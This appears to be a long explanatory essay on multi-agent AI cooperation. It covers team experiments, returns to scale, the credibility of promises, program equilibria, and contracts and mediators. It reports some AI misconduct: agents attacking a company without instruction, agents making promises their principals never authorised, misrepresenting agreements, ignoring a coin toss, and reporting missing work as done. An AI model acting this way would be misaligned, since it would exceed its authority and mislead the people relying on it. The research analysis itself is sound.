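The robot-routing experiment by Ilin and Richtárik also includes independent agents for comparison. A team of three agents that corrected one another's local objectives reached a set standard of quality in 39 of 40 runs. A single agent in charge of every robot reached it in 32, and the best of three such agents working separately reached it in 31. The three separate agents typically finished their search in about 4.5 minutes, while the team needed about 7. On the larger problem with two floors, the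 team reached the standard in 19 runs, the best of six separate agents in 16, and a single agent in 9. Teamwork therefore helped more than extra attempts alone, at least on a problem where a checking program reports the collisions.

### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

Anthropic tested teamwork on a problem that is easy to split up. It gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could use a shared forum and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which reported flaws were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code.

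With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million). But Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core code, while the coordinating agents could look anywhere, and roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the core code. Counting only flaws in the core code, the coordinating agents found about 5 per million tokens, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable.

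The comparison may understate or overstate the benefit of coordination. The coordinating agents used some of their 27 million tokens to search outside the core code, which makes them look less efficient within it. But they were also free to choose where to look, which would help agents even if they never communicated. An experiment that gave independent agents the same freedom and number of tokens would separate the effect of this freedom from the effect of coordination.

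Each method also found flaws that the other missed. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the coordinating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. The coordinating agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and they were still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate late in the run. Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat independent searching in future. The choice of model mattered far more than whether the agents coordinated, since a coordinating group running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

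### A search in physics

In a flaw search, one agent's success rarely depends on another's. But *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which agents combined partial discoveries. A fractional Chern insulator is a material in which electrons form an unusual collective state. This state usually survives only at very low temperatures because the energy gap that protects it is small. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 looked for theoretical designs with larger gaps by adjusting up to 756 numbers, and a program tested each design.

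Zhang and colleagues compared groups of up to 48 agents, which communicated through a message board, with agents that worked alone using the same tools. The table shows how many times larger the gap became for each of two starting designs.

| | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Strongest group** | 10.8 | 16.3 |
| **Six isolated agents** | 1.1 to 3.2 | 3.6, 7.5 and 11.5 (three found nothing that passed the tests) |

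In one group of 18, several agents contributed to the best version of the first design. One agent found a change that multiplied the gap by 1.3. Another raised that factor to 2.4 using a rule that several agents had worked out together. A third combined pieces that six agents had found, then refined the result to reach a factor of 10.6.

Large gains required changing two kinds of terms together, one affecting the amplitude of the electrons' wavefunctions and the other their phase. Different agents had found useful terms of each kind. Because they could reuse each other's terms, they changed both kinds in 45% of the designs they submitted, compared with fewer than 1% for isolated agents. This is good evidence that sharing changed how the agents searched.

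The study by Zhang and colleagues is weaker evidence about efficiency. They report that each agent in a group used fewer tokens and tests than an isolated agent, but 18 such agents can still use far more in total. The group tried 38 strategies in its first two hours, compared with 6 for two isolated agents, but that is fewer strategies per agent. A fair test of efficiency would give the isolated agents the same total budget as the group and keep their best design.

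### Eighty agents and one game

Agents have to coordinate more closely when the parts they build must work together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. The experiment compared models, group sizes and instructions, but had no single-agent baseline.

Agents proposed changes to the shared code as pull requests, which enter the main version only when someone merges them. Anthropic measured the share of these requests that the groups merged and how much agents worked on the same files. If other agents wrote 30% of a file, an agent's code-sharing score for that file is 0.3. The agent's overall score is an average across files, with more weight given to files where it wrote more.

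The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and abandoned many of them after they conflicted. The share they merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code.

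Keeping to separate files is a sensible way to avoid collisions, and it may be the best way to divide some projects. But it leaves nobody to make changes that affect several parts. A high merge rate also doesn't guarantee a good product. The games were poor whichever model built them, with unplayable speeds and confusing interfaces. Anthropic thinks current models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction.

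Instructions about how to organise made little difference to the groups' results. Anthropic told some groups only to form teams and work together, gave others a list of specialised teams to form, and appointed one agent as chief executive in the rest.

### How quickly the returns diminish

Many comparisons let a team use more computation than its rival in the same amount of time. In one example from *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training with collective rewards, a single agent and an organisation with up to eight hired agents each had 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to research a question. The organisation's chief executive could then write the final report without a time limit. The organisation did worse only at 3 minutes, when planning and hiring took too much of the time. Since the organisation could run many agents at once, the result shows that a team can do more by a deadline, but not that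 it uses computation more efficiently.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 show a similar pattern, according to Understanding AI. Most of the improvement came from going from 1 agent to 10. With two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates how much speed extra agents buy. He uses a formula from economics in which n agents do

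n^λ

times as much work as one agent in the same time. If λ = 1, a hundred agents do a hundred times as much. If λ = 0, they do no more than one. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because it falls when workers get in each other's way. For groups running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Ord puts it between 0.5 and 0.7. The table shows what that means.

| Agents | Work done if λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
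|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 63 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 251 | 631 |

At λ = 0.6, 100 agents work about 16 times as fast as one agent. They finish a fixed job in about a sixteenth of the time, but use 100/16 ≈ 6.3 times as many agent-hours. Doubling the number of agents raises output by about 52%, so it takes about 3.2 times as many agents to double output.

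Ord notes that his range is in line with economists' estimates for human teams. This casts doubt on the idea that a shared goal makes AI teams unusually efficient. If rivalry and concealment caused most of the losses in human teams, agents that all work on one task for one developer should lose much less. Either these agents don't fully share the goal, or most of the loss has other causes, such as duplicated work and steps that have to wait for earlier ones. Ord's estimate doesn't distinguish between these explanations. λ may also rise as developers get better at training agents to work together.

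### Training models to work together

OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in groups that pursue objectives together. Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown calls this training very difficult and credits its recent success mainly to more general and powerful models. He had long thought that earlier multi-agent methods needed too much human guidance. The newer agents decide how to organize themselves for each task, and in July 2026 hundreds of them divided up the work of attacking the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

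Brown's account leaves out how OpenAI rewards the agents. If every agent receives the same reward for the group's result, training pushes them toward a shared goal. Rewarding each agent separately could teach them to cooperate only when it increases their own reward. Brown also doesn't compare a model trained with other agents to the same model trained alone, so the effect of the group training is unknown.

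In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Brown describes multi-agent work as a way to use more computation in parallel, to avoid waiting three years for one agent's answer. He adds that it is less efficient because no single agent has all the context. 许's Chinese account of the interview, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, also lists duplicated work and communication among the sources of inefficiency.

The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent. Brown says he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and credits the underlying model instead. OpenAI doesn't know whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well as 10,000, because it considered the experiment too expensive to run.

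Ord's formula gives a rough estimate of how much time the extra agents might have saved. If λ = 0.6 also held for this model and this problem, 1,000 agents would have needed about four times as long, or 15 days instead of 88 hours. One agent would have needed about two and a half years, but only a fortieth of the agent-hours. For λ between 0.5 and 0.7, the time for one agent ranges from one year to a little over six.

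That calculation assumes that one agent would eventually reach the same result. Understanding AI interprets Brown's remark the same way, but also cites a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams scored higher than single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and only a team completed one of the tasks. Wang and colleagues' agents gained less than one point from six extra hours, which is another reason to doubt that a single agent can always match a team by working longer.

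## Can agents rely on each other's promises?

Agents can divide up work only if each can count on the others to do their parts. In the example with two tasks, a simple promise was enough, because A had no reason to break it. In other situations, such promises are much harder to believe.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for judging such promises. A promise is self-committing if the speaker does best to keep it once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, but not when it is false. Suppose two colleagues want to have dinner together, and one tells the other which restaurant she is going to. She would gain nothing by sending her colleague there and eating somewhere else, so her message passes both tests and her colleague can believe it.

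### Promises in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In Farrell and Rabin's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Susan and Roberto each decide whether to work hard on a joint project. They get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8.

Suppose Susan promises to work hard. As in the earlier version of the game, she gains by breaking her promise whatever Roberto does, here by 1 point. She also wants him to work hard whatever she plans to do, so she would make the same promise even if she meant to break it. And if Roberto knew that she would keep her word, he would still get 8 by taking it easy and only 7 by working hard, so her promise gives him no reason to work hard.

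### Aumann's example

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate can be worthless even in a game where the players would have good reason to keep it.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 9 each | 0 for A, 8 for B |
| **A defects** | 8 for A, 0 for B | 7 each |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but a risky one. If B cooperates with probability q, A gets 9q on average by cooperating and 8q + 7(1 − q) by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good only if q ≥ 7/8.

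A's promise to cooperate is self-committing, because if A expects B to believe the promise and therefore cooperate, A gets 9 by cooperating and 8 by defecting. But the promise isn't self-signalling, because A wants B to believe it even if A plans to defect. In that case, A gets 8 if B cooperates and 7 if B defects. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

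Suppose B initially thinks there is a 50% chance that A plans to cooperate. If A would make the promise whether or not it plans to cooperate, hearing the promise leaves B's estimate at 50%, and B defects. For the promise to raise B's estimate to 7/8, an A that plans to defect would have to make it at most a seventh as often as an A that plans to cooperate, but an A that plans to defect has a reason to make it every time.

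Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talking would help a good deal. One reason, which Charness takes from an earlier paper by Farrell, is that it matters when A decides. If A chooses before it speaks, Aumann's objection is compelling. If A speaks before choosing, it has to consider what B now expects. If A thinks B believed the promise, A does best to keep it, and if B understands this, B has a reason to believe it. However, distrust is just as consistent, so theory alone doesn't settle whether B will believe A.

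### What people do with promises

Charness tested this with students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing partners. In each pair, one player could send a written message stating their intended action. The table shows the results for Aumann's payoffs, a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a variant of Aumann's game that was slightly less risky for a lone cooperator and in which the sender had to choose an action before writing the message.

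| Game | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises kept | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aumann's payoffs, no message** | – | – | 17% |
| **Aumann's payoffs, message before choice** | 99% | 89% | 86% |
| **Variant, choice before message** | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, message before choice** | 79% | 10% | 2% |

With Aumann's payoffs, promises made a large difference, even though every sender had a selfish reason to make one. Senders kept their promises 89% of the time, barely above the 87.5% needed to make cooperating worthwhile, so a listener who trusted them did slightly better on average than one who didn't.

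In the Prisoner's Dilemma, students broke 64 of 71 written promises, so they weren't simply reluctant to break their word. Reversing the order of choice and message also weakened promises, as Farrell's argument predicts, though groups varied widely. Nearly everyone cooperated in two of the six groups, and cooperation soon collapsed in two others.

Promises don't always work this well with Aumann's kind of payoffs. Charness cites an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent messages and the threshold was again 7/8. Players promised to cooperate 81% of the time but did so only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without communication. When Charness repeated that game with one written message per pair, both players cooperated in 84% of pairs. The difference could come from the form of the messages or from the participants.

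### Claiming to share a goal

A shared goal would remove Aumann's objection. Suppose each player in his game values the sum of both payoffs instead of its own. The table shows what A gets for each combination of A's plan and B's action.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Private goal, A plans to cooperate** | 9 | 0 |
| **Private goal, A plans to defect** | 8 | 7 |
| **Shared goal, A plans to cooperate** | 18 | 8 |
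| **Shared goal, A plans to defect** | 8 | 14 |

With a private goal, A always prefers B to cooperate. With a shared goal, if A plans to defect, it prefers B to defect too, because that raises the total from 8 to 14. The promise to cooperate now passes both tests. Cooperating also becomes less risky, since it is worthwhile whenever the other player has at least a 3/8 chance of cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Susan and Roberto would not need a promise if they shared a goal, because each would raise the total by working hard, whatever the other did.

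But an agent can't show that it shares a goal just by claiming to. Farrell and Rabin give the example of Sally, who wants a demanding job whether or not she can do it. She would claim high ability in either case, so the employer learns nothing from her claim. An agent with a different goal is often in Sally's position, because a partner that believes they share a goal will report its priorities honestly and may give up resources for the group. Both a real teammate and an impostor would therefore say "I want what you want". If 60% of the agents that B might meet share its goal, but all the agents claim to, B should still put the chance that an agent shares its goal at 60% after hearing the claim.

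To rely on another agent's promise, an agent needs evidence that doesn't depend on the other agent's word. If both agents belong to one developer, a public instruction that names all its recipients provides some of that evidence. Agents working for different principals usually have no such instruction.

### Two coding agents on separate branches

Agents may also break promises that they have no reason to break. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, the two agents each have to add one feature to the same program. The features usually require changes to overlapping parts of the program, but they are compatible, and the experimenters wrote code that implements both. The features are small, with an average of 52 changed lines.

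Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time but can't see the partner's changes. When both have finished, software merges their work, and a small model resolves trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. In the solo baseline, one agent implements both features.

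| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The two best models succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks when agents worked in pairs, a little over half their success rate with a single agent. The drop was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. On a sample of 46 tasks, the success rate fell further as the group grew, from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

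A conference version of the study by Khatua and colleagues, from October 2026, rules out two simple explanations for the agents' failures. Splitting the work doesn't make these tasks impractical, since pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints. The features also weren't too hard to code, since pairs running on the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could implement its own feature alone.

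The agents had compatible assignments rather than one shared goal. In the prompt, the experimenters told each agent to implement its own feature and prevent conflicts, and warned that they would test the merged code. An agent pursuing only its own feature would benefit from a clean merge but would have little reason to protect its partner's feature. The experiment can't show how much better the agents would have done with a single instruction to make both features work. Still, their promises to each other were mostly about who would edit what, and neither agent gained anything by breaking them.

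### Fewer conflicts, as many failures

Agents used up to 20% of their actions on messages, but messages made no significant difference to their success. When the code from GPT-5 pairs was combined using only a standard merge, 20.4% of pairs succeeded with messages and 13.9% without. Once software had resolved the simpler conflicts, 27.9% succeeded either way, so messages had mainly prevented conflicts that software could fix.

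The useful messages were early and specific. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29% of pairs had a merge conflict, compared with 52% when it didn't. Pairs that avoided conflicts also named particular lines and files more often. From these details, agents could tell where their partners were working, but not always what their partners were building. In one case, two agents divided up the lines of a file but never discussed the values their code should use, and the merged program failed.

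Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand and assigned each a main cause:

- **Wrong expectations (42%).** An agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it weren't. For example, two agents told each other exactly where they would add related code, and one then carried on as though the other's code would not exist.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised, or the pair never set up an agreement that they could check. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had finished. Its partner relied on this, but the check was missing from the merged code.
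- **Poor communication (26%).** Agents left out information or did not answer. One asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and never got a reply.

The share of failures in which an agent actually broke a promise may be less than a third, because the category of broken commitments also includes agreements that nobody could check. The sample is small, and judging why a team failed requires interpretation.

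These failures differ from the ones that worried Aumann, in which a player breaks a promise because it gains by doing so. The agent with the missing check gained nothing. A partner therefore has to ask whether an agent can keep its promise and whether the agent can tell if it has done so, as well as whether it wants to. Even a fully shared goal would settle only whether it wants to.

Khatua and colleagues suggest that caution may make the problem worse. Developers train models to look for evidence and resist claims they can't verify, but an agent on a separate branch can't inspect its partner's work. The researchers recommend sending the partner specific details it can check, such as a function's exact name and inputs, and testing the combined code before either agent declares the work finished.

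### Newer models and checked work

Newer models do better, but unstructured pairs still trail single agents. GPT-5.5 results published on the benchmark's website in May 2026 show that one agent succeeded on 56% of tasks and two equal partners on 51% (CooperBench, 2026). Unlike the pairs in January, these partners could share code through Git, a standard version-control system, so the much smaller gap may come from the better tools as well as the better model.

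Sharing code also created a new problem in 32% of pairs, where the agents copied each other's changes and both ended up with the same code, containing only one of the two features.

GPT-5.5 did better still, at 61%, when one agent led the pair and both used a shared task list and a shared file for notes. The lead combined the other agent's code with its own and ran the tests again, so it didn't have to rely on its partner's claim that the work was done. This typically kept the lead working for another two minutes and 12 seconds after its partner had finished, about as long as the partner had spent on its feature. In a test on about 50 tasks, success fell from 62% to 42% without the task list and to 33% without the shared notes.

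*Relic* (Du, Zhang et al., 2026) found a larger gap with Claude Opus 4.6. On 47 tasks, one agent succeeded 26 times and an ordinary pair 13 times. A pair using the Relic system succeeded 28 times, but its two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance. Du and colleagues excluded 183 tasks from the full benchmark because they considered them broken, and Relic completed 371 of the remaining 469, or 79%. If the excluded tasks are broken, the earlier percentages understate how well both single agents and pairs can do.

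Relic lets agents turn a recurring problem into a rule. After several failed merges, for instance, they might require a second agent to review any change to a shared interface. Once the group approves the rule, software uses it to decide what agents should do next and to check whether they have done it. In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues gave rules from earlier teams to new agents working on a different product. The agents' programs behaved correctly in 25% of tests without the rules, 35% when the agents could read them, and 41% when software also applied them. Written rules alone produced more than half of the gain, and the rest came from not relying on each agent to follow them.

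### Promising what someone else must do

An agent may make a promise that it has no authority to make. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company in which personal agents assign work on behalf of four employees. Two of them, Alice and Carol, are data scientists who must take different tasks. One task means working with Bob, who has harassed both women and whom both privately want to avoid. The company wants every task staffed, but each woman's agent has a reason to push the other woman towards Bob.

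Across nine models, 31 of the 180 agents acting for Alice or Carol offered the other employee a favour, such as reviewing her work or handing over a project. The employees had not authorised these offers but would have had to honour them. One agent acting for Carol promised Alice access to meetings that Carol did not attend. Such offers came from 11 of 20 agents running on Claude Opus 5 and 9 of 20 running on Qwen3.8-Flash, but from none running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

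Few agents made their offers conditional on the other employee taking the task with Bob. Claude Opus 5's agents mostly promised help regardless of who took it. The offers had almost no effect on who did what. In just one run, the other agent mentioned an offer among its reasons for giving way.

To find out why agents made these offers, Taraz and colleagues examined Qwen3.8-Flash's reasoning in a larger set of 60 runs, most with stricter confidentiality instructions. They counted 81 offers. In 24, the agent was consoling a colleague who would have to take the unwanted task, and in 23 it was trying to persuade the other side to give way. Another 20 seemed to be figures of speech, such as "I'll owe you for this one", and 9 expressed thanks. One agent did consider its authority, but it decided that its offer was a modest commitment to make on Carol's behalf and did not ask her.

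An agent that receives such an offer can't judge it by the sender's incentives alone, because the sender may intend to do the favour and still be unable to deliver it if the employee never agreed. Alice's agent would have to check with Carol, or know in advance what Carol's agent may promise on her behalf.

The agents often doubted each other's accounts of what they had agreed. A language model searched the agents' reasoning and messages in 82 runs with strict confidentiality instructions, looking for signs that one agent thought another was being untruthful. It found 187 such doubts in 60 of the runs. About half concerned misrepresentations of earlier events, such as an agent describing a division of the work as settled when nobody had agreed to it. The search did not check whether the doubts were correct. Agents sometimes had good reason for doubt, since nothing in the simulation enforced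 an outcome. In one of the two runs in which the agents tossed a coin to divide the work, the losing agent kept its claim to the task it wanted.

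## Can enforceable agreements do what a shared goal does?

The agent that lost the coin toss in the simulated company could keep its claim because nothing bound it to the result. Game theorists and computer scientists have designed several ways for agents with mixed motives to bind themselves, so that cooperating serves each agent's own goal.

Much of this work starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where promising to cooperate doesn't change either player's incentive to defect. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other player gets −0.5.

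### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that plays on its behalf and can read the text of the other player's program before choosing an action. The players can achieve cooperation by both submitting the same short program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 0, so neither gains by changing programs alone. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. The players' goals haven't changed, but each player's choice of program now affects what the other does.

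The weakness is that the texts have to match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes both defect, even though the comment does nothing. Two companies that had the same idea but wrote their programs separately would almost certainly get 0 each.

### Cooperation without identical code

A program could instead base its choice on what the other program will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study one called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It checks every possible proof up to k characters long and cooperates only if one shows that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so it can't be exploited.

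When two copies of DUPOC meet, both cooperate if k is large enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.

1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If P has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
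3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove it.
4. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, P then has a short enough proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The same four steps show that two copies of CUPOD, a program that seems friendlier, defect against each other. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and in this case P is the statement that both programs defect. If proofs are limited to ten characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of that fact is so short. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since put the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

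Proving anything about a large neural network is extremely hard. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that simulates its opponent instead. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would act against it and does the same. If both players use this program with ε = 0.05, each simulation starts another until one cooperates without simulating, which takes 20 runs on average. Every program in the chain then copies that choice, so both players cooperate. An opponent that always defects meets cooperation only 5% of the time and averages 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075, far less than the 1 it could have had by cooperating.

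With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new simulations on average, and the process can go on forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that they all stop simulating together. They also prove that without a shared sequence, programs of this kind can't support every agreement that Tennenholtz's can.

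A rougher method is to have language models read code and guess what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code for 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

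In a second experiment, agents running on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and could revise them after reading the opponent's last version. Agents told to deceive did not score substantially better than their opponents. That is encouraging, but the strategies in the first experiment came from a public library and were not written to fool a reader.

### What the folk theorem guarantees

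Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, prove that any two-player game with a finite number of actions has a set of conditional commitment devices whose equilibria include every feasible outcome that gives both players at least their security levels. A player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself, whatever the other player does. The devices are voluntary, so either player can decline to commit and play the original game.

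In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself at least 0 by defecting, so the theorem covers the outcome in which both get 1. It also covers much less attractive outcomes. If B always cooperates and A cooperates only a third of the time, A averages 1.33 and B averages 0. This is also an equilibrium, because B would do no better by refusing.

Conditional commitments can be circular. If A commits to doing whatever B does, and B commits to doing the opposite of A, no pair of actions satisfies both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each player's commitment device respond only to the other player's device, not to the action it produces. In their example, two people getting divorced each hire a lawyer whose type is known to the other lawyer. Flexible lawyers cooperate with flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, while tough lawyers are always aggressive.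 A client never does worse by hiring a flexible lawyer, and if both clients hire one, they settle.

Some agreements also need a fair lottery. Suppose two players each choose whether to fight for a prize or give it up. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. If the players randomise separately, the best they can both average is 3.125. A fair lottery to choose a single fighter would give them 5 each on average, and they can run it themselves. Each player submits a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides who fights. As long as one player picks its number evenly at random, the result is too, so the other player can't rig it.

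Like a shared goal, enforceable agreements can make the best joint plan an equilibrium, though not the only one. But the theorem covers only outcomes in which no agent falls below its security level. An agent that shares the group's goal would accept a loss of 1 to give a teammate 10, while an agent with a private goal would need compensation to do so.

### Contracts and mediators

A contract can provide that compensation. Suppose both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree that anyone who defects pays the other 0.6.

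| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1 each | 0.1 for A, 0.9 for B |
| **A defects** | 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B | 0 each |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, and any payment above 0.5 has the same effect. But someone has to observe who defected and collect the money. How the agents commit to payments also matters. Economists have shown that cooperation fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each player can only announce its own payments, without the other's agreement. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) avoids such problems by having players commit to payments in small steps, so the others can punish anyone who deviates before the game has changed much.

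A mediator works without payments. Each agent can delegate its decision to a third party that has published its plan. If both agents delegate, the mediator cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that agent. Delegating is never worse than defecting, because it earns 1 instead of 0 if the other agent also delegates, and otherwise the mediator defects anyway. The agents have to trust the mediator to follow its plan, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) warns that mediators may pursue their own interests.

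### Merging two goals into one

The most radical proposal would turn mixed motives into an actual shared goal. Wei Dai compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that can either trade or merge. Trade involves bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because one side lacks information. A merger avoids some of these costs, but a merged company still has to stop its employees from serving themselves. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggests that AIs could escape this last problem. They would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their goals,

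U = wU_A + (1 − w)U_B,

and transfer all their information and resources to it. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. AIs that can't merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue U, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they had done so. Dai notes that this might stop working when only two groups are left, because nobody remains to act as the third party.

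A small difference in weights can give one side everything. Suppose A and B merge to share 10 units of computing power, and each values its own share at one point per unit. With w = 0.51, the merged AI gives all 10 units to A's projects. If instead each side values x units at √x, so that each extra unit adds less value, the same weights give A 5.2 units and B 4.8. Parties with goals like those in the first case would need to fix the shares in advance or draw the weights by lottery. The proposal also assumes that each AI has a definite goal that someone can write down and average with the other's. Nobody knows how to extract such a goal from a language model.

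### Six language models and four mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether language models can use such mechanisms. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player game about contributing to a common pool, a trust game between an investor and a partner, and a pricing game that rewards undercutting. Every model played with every other. The researchers added one mechanism at a time:

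- **Repetition.** The same agents meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and remember the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but agents see a new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.
- **Mediation.** Each agent proposes a plan for a mediator, the agents vote, and each decides whether to delegate to the winner.
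- **Contracts.** Each agent proposes payments that depend on the players' actions, the agents vote, and the winning contract takes effect if they accept it.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
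|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, full history | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, only the oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated with any regularity, and selection eliminated it. Repetition, mediation or contracts made selection favor cooperation instead, because the models that used the mechanism well earned more.

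Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms, with reputation represented by its full-history version, can in theory support full cooperation, so the differences come from how the models handle them. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that some mechanisms are easier to understand. A contract states how the payoffs change, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to interpret its partner's record, and the models did this badly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

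Scores for individual models differed widely. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557 and was sometimes too generous. But one good proposal was often enough for the whole group, and in most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

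The near-perfect scores after selection are less impressive than they look, because selection only changed the proportions of the same six models, none of which had been trained to exploit a mechanism. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. No group was told to maximise the joint total, so the experiment can't show whether contracts do as well as a shared goal.

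### Cooperating with a similar agent

Two copies of one model might cooperate without a contract if they have an accurate idea of how similar they are and each treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. If A expects B to make the same choice as itself with probability s, it expects a payoff of s − 0.5(1 − s) from cooperating and 1.5(1 − s) from defecting. Cooperating looks better when s is above 2/3.

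Tewolde reports that current models lack one. In a follow-up study, models generally cooperated more when told that their partner was more similar to them. But it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful comparison of the models' strategies or from a random control, and models tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. An opponent could exploit such a model by reporting a high similarity score.

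### Contracts that agents write themselves

In CoopEval, the agents only had to attach payments to a few actions. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested a harder task in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two copies of a model, Red and Blue, cross a 4 × 4 board of red and blue squares. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. Apart from two green chips, each player starts with 14 chips of its own colour. A player gets 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for every chip it has left, but gets nothing if it doesn't reach the goal.

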